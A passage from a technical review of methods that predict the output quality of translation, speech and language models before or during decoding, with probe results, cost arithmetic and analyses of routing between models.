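| English–Spanish | 0.657 | 0.681 | 0.524 | 0.352 |

These correlations are much higher than the 0.42 that Fathullah and colleagues found for BERTScore, but the data, the model and the type of correlation all differ. COMET also uses the source text, which may make its scores easier to predict from the source. Fathullah and Gales did not test another model's encoder or a length baseline, so even the correlation of 0.756 doesn't show that the NAP uses information specific to Flan-T5.

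The Spanish NAP predicts the quality of German translations almost as well as that of Spanish ones, which suggests that part of the prediction is general. The correlations fall further when the source language changes. These results could mean that the NAPs estimate how difficult an English sentence is, or that they measure how well Flan-T5 has encoded it, since both NAPs use the same encoder.

Fathullah and Gales then used the NAP's gradient. For each encoding eᵢ, the gradient gᵢ gives the direction in which a small change raises the predicted COMET score fastest. They added

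δᵢ = α |eᵢ| gᵢ / |gᵢ|

to the encoding, where vertical bars mean the length of a vector, and let the unchanged decoder translate from the result. With α = 0.5, every encoding moves by half its own length. For example, if an encoding is (3, 4), its length is 5. If the gradient points along the second axis, the new encoding is (3, 6.5).

This raised the average COMET score for English–German translation from 58.8 to 61.4 for Flan-T5 Small, from 64.3 to 66.0 for Base and from 68.1 to 69.9 for Large. The Spanish NAP also improved German translations. A similar method reduced Whisper's errors on recordings of meetings, though less for larger models. It had little or no effect on audiobooks, where Whisper already did well.

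BLEU, however, hardly changed, going from 19.8 to 19.6 for German and from 23.2 to 23.3 for Spanish. Fathullah and Gales looked at the outputs and found two reasons. Some changes replaced a word with one closer in meaning to the reference word but not identical to it. In other cases, the original translation had stopped too early, and the new one continued with words that the reference didn't contain.

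These are real improvements if the examples are typical. But the NAP learned to predict COMET scores, so the method could also push translations towards changes that raise those scores without improving quality. Human ratings, or a metric built on a different encoder, would show how much of the gain is genuine.

The experiment shows that the NAP's gradient affects something the decoder uses, since changing a feature the decoder does not use would not have improved COMET. But the direction could still represent general difficulty. Moving the encodings towards those of easy sentences might make the decoder produce safer wording and complete translations, even if the gradient carried no information about Flan-T5's particular weaknesses. One useful control would be to move the encodings the same distance in a random direction. A second would be to use the gradient of a predictor trained on another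 system's COMET scores. If the second control worked equally well, the useful direction would not depend on Flan-T5's own errors.

### Comparing models that disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests the two explanations more directly in language models that answer questions. Its probes were trained to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using internal vectors either from that model or from another that had read the same question. Across all the questions, the model's own vectors gave no consistent advantage.

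This could happen because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Their outcomes matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts whether one model will succeed also works fairly well for another. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

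On factual questions, the model's own vectors now did slightly better. In a version of the test that also included a larger model, their advantage on trivia questions was 1.5 to 3.4 points of AUROC. The advantage was largest for Gemma 2 9B, for which the published figures imply about 53% with its own vectors and 50% with the best alternative. In mathematics, the model's own vectors had no advantage even on these questions.

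The test also puts the other model's vectors at a disadvantage. In training, signs that the other model will succeed usually mean the target model will too, but on the test questions they always mean the target model will fail. The gap is still evidence that vectors contain information about a particular model, but it overstates how much a model's own vectors help.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, also found no advantage in having a model predict its own correctness. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. But Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which model can better tell Llama's easy questions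 from its hard ones.

Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difference between facts and mathematics comes from memory. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem. Translation may involve both. If so, the model's own encodings would help with a rare medical term, while any good encoder would be enough for a long, complicated sentence.

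### Predicting the difference between two translation models

The same idea would work for NAPs. Write the quality of two systems' translations of a text x as

q_A(x) = s(x) + a(x) and q_B(x) = s(x) + b(x)

where s is the part they share, and a and b are specific to each system. Subtracting one from the other removes s and leaves a(x) − b(x). An estimator of shared difficulty gives both systems the same prediction, so it can't predict this difference.

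Fathullah and colleagues came close to this experiment when they trained a NAP on the difference in BERTScore between T5 Small and T5 Large. Using it to choose which news sentences to send to the larger model worked better than using NAPs trained on either model's score alone, so the difference is at least partly predictable. But the smaller model may fall further behind on difficult sentences, and then the difference would still depend on difficulty. Comparing two systems of similar quality but with different training data would avoid most of this problem.

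A test should train two predictors on the same differences between the two systems' scores, one using the systems' own encodings and the other using encodings from two unrelated encoders of similar size and quality. If neither can predict the differences, the usable information is mostly shared difficulty. If both do equally well, they learn about the systems from the training scores and don't need the systems' encodings. Only a clear advantage for the systems' own encodings would show that the predictor reads their state.

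Noise makes the difference between the two systems' scores harder to predict than the scores themselves. Suppose the scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a tenth of each variance is independent noise. The difference then has a variance of 0.4, of which 0.2 is noise. Even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured difference, so the test would need many sentences.

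The French data of Marmonier and colleagues would suit this test. Two of their nine systems, NLLB-3.3B and MADLAD-400-3B, are encoder-decoder models with almost the same average COMET score (0.893 and 0.896), and both translated all 6,028 sentences. The predictors could be trained on other English–French text and tested on these sentences, with TER as a check on COMET's preference for short sentences.

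## Can a language model's success be predicted before its first token?

A NAP needs an encoder, but most large language models are decoder-only, meaning the same layers process the prompt and produce the answer. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the question "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", the vector for "country" contains nothing about Hungerford. Only the last vector can reflect the whole prompt, so researchers usually use that one instead of pooling.

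*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee et al., 2026) calls this vector the prefill state because the model computes it during the prefill, the single pass in which it processes the prompt. The prefill state exists before the first token of the answer, but it holds less than a full set of encodings. While answering, the model also uses stored vectors for the earlier prompt tokens, so the prefill state alone doesn't determine the answer, even with greedy decoding.

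These experiments also measure quality differently. Most use questions with one right answer, or programs that either pass or fail their tests, so AUROC here measures how well a predictor separates right answers from wrong ones, not familiar inputs from OOD ones.

### Training a probe on the prefill state

To get training labels, researchers run the model on many questions, save the prefill state for each one, and mark each answer as right or wrong. The simplest probe needs only two averages. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compute the mean prefill state μ₁ of the questions that the model answered correctly and the mean μ₀ of those it got wrong. The difference w = μ₁ − μ₀ is a direction, and the score of a new prefill state h is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint:

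score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|, where μ = (μ₁ + μ₀) / 2

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with μ₁ = (4, 2) and μ₀ = (0, −1). Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2, 0.5). A question with the prefill state (3, 2) gets a score of (1 × 4 + 1.5 × 3) / 5 = 1.7. The score is positive, so the probe predicts that the model will answer correctly.

Other researchers use logistic regression, which turns the vector h into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · h)) that the answer will be right. Training chooses the weights w to minimise the average loss, which is −ln p for each right answer and −ln(1 − p) for each wrong one.

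In an early test, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that this work used proprietary models and came without code, so others could not easily repeat it.

### Moving from trivia to other questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on trivia questions and then applied it to other kinds of question without retraining. One baseline was stated confidence, the model's own estimate of how likely it was to answer correctly. The other was a classifier trained on the same labels, but with text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. The table shows the AUROC in percent, averaged over the six models.

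| Test questions | Stated confidence | Question text | Prefill probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar) | 57 | 81 | 78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 58 | 66 | 75 |
| Countries of cities | 63 | 68 | 84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 55 | 61 | 66 |
| Simple sums | 61 | 44 | 83 |
| School mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 54 | 57 | 56 |

On familiar trivia, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe for five of the six models, so predicting success there doesn't require the model's own vectors. On cities and birth years, the probe beat both baselines for every model. The prefill state therefore seems to contain information about the model's knowledge that carries over to new subjects, while the text classifier depends more on features of the trivia set. Stated confidence was usually weak. The one exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, where stated confidence reached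 91%, compared with 84% for the probe.

None of the methods predicted success on GSM8K. The trivia probe worked on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't be the reason. GSM8K problems need several steps, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of them, which suggests that they answered without writing the steps out. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question generally did reasonably well, so the problem seems to be the transfer from trivia. Training on more trivia questions didn't help. The probe did about as well with 2,560 of them as with all 48,540, but its AUROC on GSM8K stayed near 50% at every training size.

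### How much the words of the prompt predict

A probe trained on mathematics can predict success in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematics and programming problems. Chat models add a few fixed tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the answer, and a probe can use the vector at any of these positions. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every combination of position and layer, and chose the best one on separate validation problems.

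They trained the probes on several targets: the share of 5 or 50 sampled answers that were correct, whether the greedy answer was correct, whether the most common of five answers was correct, and whether at least one of five was correct.

They also trained two baselines on the same labels. One used only the prompt's word count. The other used TF-IDF, which describes a text by the words it contains and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. In the table, success means a correct majority answer for mathematics and at least one working program out of five for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The figures are AUROCs in percent.

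| Problems | Model | Word count | TF-IDF | Prefill probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (MATH) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68 | 76 | 85 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59 | 57 | 78 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61 | 84 | 90 |

The probe is the best method in all three cases, but its lead over TF-IDF ranges from 6 to 21 points. In programming, the words of the problem are enough to predict most of what the probe can. The probes transferred fairly well between the two kinds of mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on contest problems had an AUROC of 72% on word problems, compared with 77% for one trained on word problems.

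Lugoloobi and colleagues also used problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, because students' results show how hard people found each one. The probes' predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with this human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. Part of the difference arises because five samples give a noisy estimate of a success rate, but the correlation was still only 0.64 for the two models with 50 samples per problem. The prefill state seems to represent a problem's difficulty for students more clearly than whether the model will solve it.

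*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives stronger reason for doubt. In small models, a probe on the hidden state predicted correct answers only 2.4 points more accurately than the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise. On the most obscure questions it did 2.5 points worse. The baselines were hard to beat because one included the question's category, which explained most of the variation in difficulty. The same kind of probe beat TF-IDF by a clear 7.4 points when predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation, similar to the one Kossen and colleagues gave for uncertainty, is that refusal depends on the model itself, while correctness also depends on the world.

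Even a useful probe may add little to a simple choice of model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, with five options: two smaller models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with low, medium or high reasoning effort. For each problem, they chose the option with the highest value of

predicted probability of success − λ × cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of high reasoning effort for about $12.60 instead of $40. But GPT-OSS with medium effort on every problem reached 91.4% for $11.80, so most of the saving was available without a probe. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone was as accurate as the router and cost slightly less.

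### Removing the effect of prompt length

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) examined more closely whether a probe might predict success just by detecting the length of the prompt, since longer problem descriptions tend to be harder. The experiment used 444 LiveCodeBench problems and Qwen3-4B, a small language model whose first program passed the tests for 40% of them.

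Di Cicco removed this information from the prefill state one dimension at a time. For each of the 2,560 dimensions, a straight line fitted to the training problems predicts the value hⱼ from the number of prompt tokens n. Subtracting the prediction leaves a residual:

rⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

If the line for one dimension is 0.2 + 0.001n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt, the predicted value for a 500-token prompt is 0.7. Subtracting that from an actual value of 1.1 leaves a residual of 0.4. A probe trained on the residuals can no longer use any linear effect of length.

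The original probe had an average AUROC of 88.1% over 50 random splits into training and test problems. Removing the effect of prompt length lowered this to 84.2%, while prompt length alone reached 65.7%. More flexible models of prompt length did no better, so length explains only a small part of the probe's success.

The 22-point lead over prompt length probably overstates how informative the prefill state is, because length is a weak baseline. TF-IDF reached 84% to 86% on LiveCodeBench for two similar small models in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, but Di Cicco didn't test it. Di Cicco also stopped each program at 1,024 tokens, so some problems may have failed only because their solutions didn't fit, and it might be possible to predict from the prompt how long a working program has to be. The reported margin of 0.8 points measures variation across repeated splits of the same 444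 problems, so the uncertainty for new problems is larger.

### A new programming language or benchmark

Real inputs often differ from the training problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested how well several predictors of code correctness work despite this difference. Most of their tests predict correctness only after a program has been written. They first had Qwen3-Coder-30B and GPT-OSS-20B write up to ten programs per problem. They then gave the model the problem and one finished program and asked whether the program was correct. The probe used the hidden state just before the model's "yes" or "no".

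In this set-up one can predict either whether the verdict will be right or whether the program is right. How well a probe predicted the verdict's correctness depended heavily on its training data. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's AUROC averaged 76% when it was trained and tested on the same programming language, and 67% when the language changed between Python, C++ and Java. After training on LiveCodeBench, the probe reached 70% there but only 48% on BigCodeBench, a set of more practical programming tasks. Using the verdict's probability as the predictor gave a lower AUROC of 64%, which didn't change with the language.

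Campos and colleagues looked for the dimensions that control the verdict by copying their values from one input to another and checking whether the verdict changed. Restricting the probe to six such dimensions made it more robust for Qwen3-Coder, where its score fell only from 76% to 73% in a new language. The restriction had no such advantage on GPT-OSS, and it didn't help to predict whether the program was right.

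The paper also includes one true pre-generation test, which compares probes at three points, all trained to predict whether a program passes its tests. The table shows their AUROC in percent for familiar and new programming languages.

| What the model has processed | Qwen3-Coder, familiar | Qwen3-Coder, new | GPT-OSS, familiar | GPT-OSS, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 89.1 | 75.5 | 72.0 | 66.9 |
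| Problem and its own program | 89.5 | 79.5 | 86.4 | 67.3 |
| Problem, program and request for a verdict | 88.6 | 77.9 | 85.1 | 70.4 |

For Qwen3-Coder in a familiar language, a probe applied before generation, when only the problem is available, predicts success as well as one applied after the program is written. The later probes therefore mostly detect which problems the model tends to fail. When Campos and colleagues compared a working and a failing program for the same problem, the probe on Qwen3-Coder's finished program picked the working one only 62% of the time. For GPT-OSS the figure was 78%, which fits the much larger improvement in prediction once that model's program is available. Before generation the figure is necessarily close to 50%, because all the programs for a problem start from the same prompt.

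The pre-generation probe scores 14 points lower on Qwen3-Coder and 5 points lower on GPT-OSS when it is applied to a new language, even though the problems are of the same kind. It would help to collect some labelled examples in the new language before using such a probe.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the answer. If one step in that chain determines whether the answer is right, the prefill state may not yet encode the outcome.

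*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes to predict which answer a model would eventually give, right or wrong, from its state before any reasoning. How well they worked depended on the task. On questions about social situations and anachronisms, the AUROC was almost 100% for all five models, so the answer was largely determined before the reasoning began. On logic puzzles, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most, the AUROC was 69% to 88%.

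Lugoloobi and colleagues report that their probe's average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B falls from 78% with low reasoning effort to 64% with high effort. More reasoning might therefore make success harder to predict, though the individual results behind these averages are less clear.

| Problems in the test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 84.8 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
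| AMC (2,975) | 79.3 | 73.5 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 76.7 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 73.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |

The reported average leaves out the AMC and gives the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder mathematics contest, as much weight as the 5,000 in MATH. With high effort, GPT-OSS solved 28 of those 30, so the 37.5% depends on how the probe ranked two failures. Without AIME, the average falls by only 4 points. AIME also accounts for the gain from a small neural network, which seemed to recover most of the loss.

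The decline on the AMC is better evidence. GPT-OSS solved 60% of those problems with low effort and 84% with high effort, and the remaining failures were harder to predict. The AUROC of TF-IDF also fell, from 69% to 63%, so part of the decline is unrelated to the prefill state.

Sampling also limits how well success can be predicted, because a reasoning model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model solves half of its problems with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.1, a predictor given these exact probabilities would have an AUROC of 90%. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, its AUROC would be 70%, and no pre-generation probe could do better.

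Perhaps a few tokens of reasoning are enough to get past this limit. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, found that probes could predict eventual correctness well after only a few reasoning tokens. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, argues that such probes mostly detect how difficult the problem is. When a test contains several attempts at each problem, its AUROC is a mixture:

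AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of right-wrong pairs of attempts in which both attempts are at the same problem. David used one attempt per problem, so λ was zero and the result could come entirely from differences in problem difficulty.

To separate the two parts, Bulut used 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts each by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. After four tokens, a probe had an AUROC of 84.9% over all problems, close to David's 84%. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, the same probe had an AUROC of 49.6% between attempts at the same problem, which is about chance. A new probe, trained only on differences between attempts at the same problem, reached 55.6% after 32 tokens, so the early reasoning contained a little information about whether that attempt would succeed.

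In a much larger collection of answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted whether each attempt would succeed from the success of other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 87.3% without using any text or hidden state from the attempt itself, so a method can reach an AUROC this high by measuring only the problem's difficulty. The method isn't practical for a new problem, because someone would have to generate the other attempts first.

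In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found more information about individual attempts in a model's early reasoning. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for every token. On artificial logic questions, a probe on the first 48 reasoning tokens had an AUROC of 75.8%, compared with 51.5% for token confidence, counting only attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer. On a second set of questions, simple features of the question combined with token confidence predicted success about as well as the probe. But given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe ranked the right one higher 74% of the time.

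That figure is based on 73 pairs, and the same test on school mathematics was inconclusive. Still, the figure suggests that on some tasks an attempt can start to go wrong within a few dozen tokens. The prefill state is the same for both attempts, so it can't contain this information.

### Comparing predictions before and after the answer

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) followed predictions through the whole chain of reasoning. They used greedy decoding, so each problem had only one possible outcome. Half of the answers in each test were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. For the text baseline, they trained BERT, an older language model, to predict success from the prompt.

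| Model and problems | Text baseline, before | Probe, before | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra | 53.5 | 60.0 | 60.1 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiads | 69.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school exams | 66.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | 60.1 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 67.4 (90% complete), 80.2 |
| Mistral 7B, olympiads | 68.8 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
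| Mistral 7B, school exams | 65.5 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |

In most rows, giving the probe half of the reasoning adds almost nothing to its accuracy. On olympiad problems, the probe on Llama is as accurate before the first token as after the last. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the model represents its chance of success early, but a probe that detected only a problem's difficulty would give the same result, since difficulty doesn't change as the model works. Before generation, the probe beats the text baseline by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 problems per test, the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

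The large jump for Mistral on algebra comes in the last tenth of the answer. These problems are multiple-choice, and when Mistral's result matched none of the options, it often wrote that the question might contain a mistake. Such remarks are an easy sign of failure, but they appear only once the reasoning is nearly finished. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that token confidence separates right from wrong reasoning best near the end.

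Waiting until the model has answered improves the prediction much more on questions that test medical knowledge. Alkiek and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model so that its hidden states would predict whether its answer would be correct, before the first token and after the last. The table shows the AUROC in percent, averaged over direct answers and answers with reasoning.

| Questions | Question text | Before the answer | After the answer |
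|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 53 | 63 | 83 |
| General reasoning (BBH) | 74 | 81 | 92 |

The wording of a medical question is almost no help in predicting whether the model will answer correctly, probably because success depends on whether it has learned a particular fact. The difficulty of the reasoning tasks is easier to recognise from the text. The special training raised the later probe's AUROC on MedQA by 12 points and the earlier probe's by at most 4, so the gap between them would be roughly 8 to 12 points with the original model, instead of 20.

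Alkiek and colleagues then used both probes in a system that decided whether a direct answer was good enough or the model should reason first. If the earlier probe predicted failure, the system could skip the direct answer. When they tuned the system for a single model on one device, the best setting on all three tasks was never to skip, so the system always produced the direct answer and relied on the later probe to judge it.

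## When does predicting quality first save computation?

Predicting quality first avoids some decoding, but it means deciding without the evidence in the finished output. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much computation the decoding takes and how much that evidence would have improved the decision.

### How much faster is the prediction?

Fathullah and colleagues timed T5 and their NAPs on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. The table shows how long each took to process the 8,079 test sentences from talks.

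| T5 model | Greedy decoding | Beam of 4 | Beam of 12 | NAP on the same encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 41.9 s | 85.9 s | 178.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Base | 117.7 s | 270.3 s | 537.6 s | 5.5 s |
| Large | 313.7 s | 583.4 s | 826.6 s | 17.9 s |

The large NAP is 46 times faster than T5 Large with a beam of 12, but only about 17.5 times faster than T5 Large with greedy decoding. A larger model can be a better use of computation than a wider beam. *OWLS* (2025) compares speech models that use roughly equal computation per recording. A model with 0.25 billion parameters and a beam of 10 had a WER of 8.33%, while one with 9 billion parameters and greedy decoding had 4.52%. The 17.5 ratio is more relevant for a system that uses a larger model instead of a wider beam.

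For speech, the table gives the real-time factor, which is processing time divided by audio length. The figures are for the harder LibriSpeech recordings, with greedy decoding.

| Whisper model | Transcription | NAP on the same encoder | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0480 | 0.0014 | 7.62% |
| Medium | 0.0722 | 0.0024 | 6.26% |
| Large-V2 | 0.1029 | 0.0031 | 5.16% |

The medium NAP is 43 times faster than transcription with Whisper Large-V2, and the large NAP is 33 times faster.

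These ratios are smaller for newer systems. Based on Zhou and colleagues' measurements of Whisper large-v3, encoding alone would be 9 to 21 times faster than full transcription, but only about 3 to 7 times faster than their accelerated version. Skipping the decoder also saves less in some newer models because their decoders are much smaller. Whisper large-v3-turbo, for example, has 32 encoder layers but only 4 decoder layers, according to *Fine-tuning Whisper for Pashto ASR* (2026).

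The full speed-up also applies only when nobody needs the output. A company that discards bad recordings still has to transcribe the ones it keeps. With the medium NAP and Whisper Large-V2, discarding 10% of the recordings before transcription would save about 8% of the computation. Keeping only the best 5%, for example as training data, would make the job almost 14 times faster.

### The cost of routing

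Consider routing between a small and a large model. Let p be the cost of a prediction, s the cost of running the small model, L the cost of running the large one, and f the share of inputs that go to the large model. Predicting first costs, per input,

p + (1 − f)s + fL

The alternative is to run the small model on everything and send its least certain outputs to the large model. This costs

s + fL

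Predicting first reduces total computation by fs − p, so it helps when p is less than fs. It saves only the small model's computation on inputs that go to the large model anyway.

With the medium NAP, Whisper Small and Whisper Large-V2, p is 0.0024, s is 0.0480 and L is 0.1029. Predicting first takes less computation than running the small model first when more than 5% of the recordings go to the large model. At 30%, it takes 0.067 instead of 0.079, a saving of 15%.

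For T5, the break-even point depends on the beam size and the predictor. With a beam of 12, the large NAP breaks even when 10% of the sentences go to T5 Large. With greedy decoding, T5 Small is so fast that the break-even point rises to 43%. Using the NAP on T5 Small's encoder lowers it to 6%.

The formula applies when the prediction is extra work. If the predictor uses the small model's own frozen encoder, the small model can decode from the same encodings. The encoder pass is then wasted only on inputs that go to the large model, and the saving becomes f(s − p), ignoring the small network on top. Predicting first saves computation at any f above zero.

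Running the small model first can take more computation than using the large model for everything. With the Whisper figures, this happens when more than 53% of the recordings go to the large model, whereas predicting first still saves computation until about 96% do. Predicting first also reduces waiting. Assuming average speeds, a 10-second recording sent to the large model takes about 1.05 seconds with prediction first and 1.51 seconds with the small model first.

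Training the predictor also takes computation. Transcribing LibriSpeech's 960 training hours with Whisper Small to count its errors would take about 46 hours at the measured speed. At f = 30%, predicting first saves 0.012 hours of computation per hour of audio, so it would make up for those 46 hours after about 3,800 hours of audio, not counting the time to train the predictor on the results. A threshold on the small model's entropy doesn't require this training.

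Routing can also be worthwhile when the two models need about the same amount of computation. *Mega-ASR* (2026) describes a router that sends clean recordings to an existing recogniser and degraded ones to a version adapted to noise. The router is meant to improve accuracy, because the adapted version is less suitable for some clean speech. If the system decoded before routing, it would have to transcribe every rerouted recording twice.

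### Routing between two Whisper models

Fathullah and colleagues routed the harder LibriSpeech recordings between Whisper Small and Whisper Large-V2, and compared the results with those of Whisper Medium alone. The confidence and entropy methods have to run Whisper Small first. The last column uses the cost formula to estimate the share of recordings that each method had to send to the large model to match Whisper Medium's WER.

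| Method | WER at Medium's speed | Real-time factor at Medium's WER | Share sent to Large-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Medium alone | 6.26% | 0.0722 | – |
| Confidence of Whisper Small | 6.19% | 0.0707 | 22% |
| Entropy of Whisper Small | 6.09% | 0.0677 | 19% |
| NAP, WER of Large-V2 | 5.94% | 0.0645 | 26% |
| NAP, WER of Small | 5.89% | 0.0640 | 25% |
| NAP, number of errors by Large-V2 | 5.77% | 0.0596 | 17% |
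| NAP, number of errors by Small | 5.57% | 0.0534 | 5% |

The best NAP lowers the WER from 6.26% to 5.57% at the same speed, or cuts the computation by 26% at the same WER. Whisper Large-V2 alone is more accurate, at 5.16%, but takes about 43% longer than this router.

The NAPs trained on WER seem to select recordings slightly less well than entropy does, since they send more of them to the large model. They still need less computation because they avoid decoding those recordings twice. The NAP trained on Whisper Small's error count seems to select much better than entropy. If it had sent 19% of recordings to the large model, as entropy did, its real-time factor would have been about 0.061, so roughly half of its advantage over entropy comes from using less computation to select recordings, and the rest from selecting them better.

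These shares are rough because the formula uses average amounts of computation. A recording that makes Whisper Small repeat itself takes unusually long to decode, so skipping it saves more than the average. The NAP may therefore have sent more than 5% of the recordings to the large model.

### Which target to predict

Predicted WER and predicted error count can rank recordings differently. Suppose Whisper Small gets 2 words wrong in a 5-word recording and 6 wrong in a 40-word recording. The WERs are 40% and 15%, so a router that predicts WER sends the short recording to the large model. If the large model halves the errors in either recording, it removes one error from the short one and three from the long one. A collection's WER is its total errors divided by its total words, so sending the long recording lowers it more.

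That argument depends on the large model taking the same time on both recordings. If time grew in proportion to length, the short recording would be the better choice, because the large model would remove more errors per second of computation. Whisper's encoder takes the same time on both because of the padding, but its decoder takes longer on the longer transcript. Error counts may also be easier to learn than WER, because a single mistake in a very short clip produces an extreme WER.

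Counting errors probably gave the NAPs an advantage over entropy as well. Entropy is usually averaged per token, like WER, so summing it over the transcript would have been a fairer baseline. Fathullah and colleagues don't report that comparison.

One model's WER or error count doesn't measure how much the other model would help. Fathullah and colleagues illustrate this with two models' BERTScores (between 0 and 1) on two inputs.

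| Input | Small model | Large model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

If the large model gets the input with the lower quality, B, the average score is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55. If it gets the input with the larger difference, A, the average is (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RouteLMT*, derive the general rule. Let z be 1 when an input goes to the large model and 0 otherwise, and let q_S and q_L be the quality of the two models' outputs. Then

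average quality = average of q_S + average of z(q_L − q_S)

Routing can change only the second average, so if the number of calls to the large model is fixed, the large model should get the inputs with the largest difference.

On the 2020 news, the T5 router trained on this difference did best. It could produce better output than T5 Base at the same speed, or equally good output faster. But the choice of model affected quality less than the difference in model size suggests, since T5 Small averaged 64.4 on those sentences and T5 Large 65.9.

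For speech, this target failed because the difference was usually zero. In *Big model only for hard audios*, Malard, Zaiem and Algayres (2023) got a simpler version to work with Whisper Tiny and Whisper Small. Their router used Whisper Small's encoder and predicted only whether Tiny would have a higher WER than Small. Tiny did at least as well as Small on 52% of recordings from CommonVoice, a collection of volunteers' speech, so the two classes were almost balanced. The router classified 68.2% of the recordings correctly.

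A yes-or-no target treats one extra error the same as twenty. The router's savings were modest. Whisper Small alone had a WER of 13.3%, while the router reached 13.7% with 88% of Small's operations, or 15.4% with 66%. Decoding with Tiny first and using its entropy gave a WER of 14.0% with 94% of Small's operations. Whisper Base, which is between Tiny and Small in size, did slightly better than the router with a similar number of operations. Routing may therefore be most useful when no suitable model of intermediate size exists.

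### How much the difference target adds in translation

Luo and colleagues tested their rule with two translation models, of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, translating between English and either Chinese or Russian. Their router adapts the small model and predicts from its prefill state. Each method sent 30% of the sentences to the large model. The table shows how much the large model improved the translations of those sentences, in XCOMET points (0 to 100).

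| How the router chooses | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.83 |
| Longest sentences | 9.35 |
| Difference predicted by XLM-RoBERTa | 11.02 |
| Difficulty predicted by Sentinel-src-24 | 11.27 |
| Small model's quality, predicted from its prefill state | 11.77 |
| Difference, predicted from the small model's prefill state | 12.13 |
| Small model's true quality | 16.73 |
| True difference | 19.48 |

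Predicting the difference instead of the quality adds only 0.36 points. On medical text the gain is 0.17 points, and on colloquial text predicting quality is slightly better (8.92 compared with 8.87). The small model's true quality and the true difference have a Spearman correlation of 0.67, so a rough prediction of one is often a usable prediction of the other. If both were known exactly, the gap between the two targets would be larger, at 2.75 points.

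The large model also makes some translations much worse. Of the sentences the difference router sent to it, 8.2% lost at least five points, compared with 7.1% under random routing. In one headline, the small model left the abbreviation "WA" unchanged, while the large model wrongly expanded it to Western Australia. A predictor would have to anticipate that particular mistake, and checking the small model's translation wouldn't reveal it either.

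### Judging the finished output

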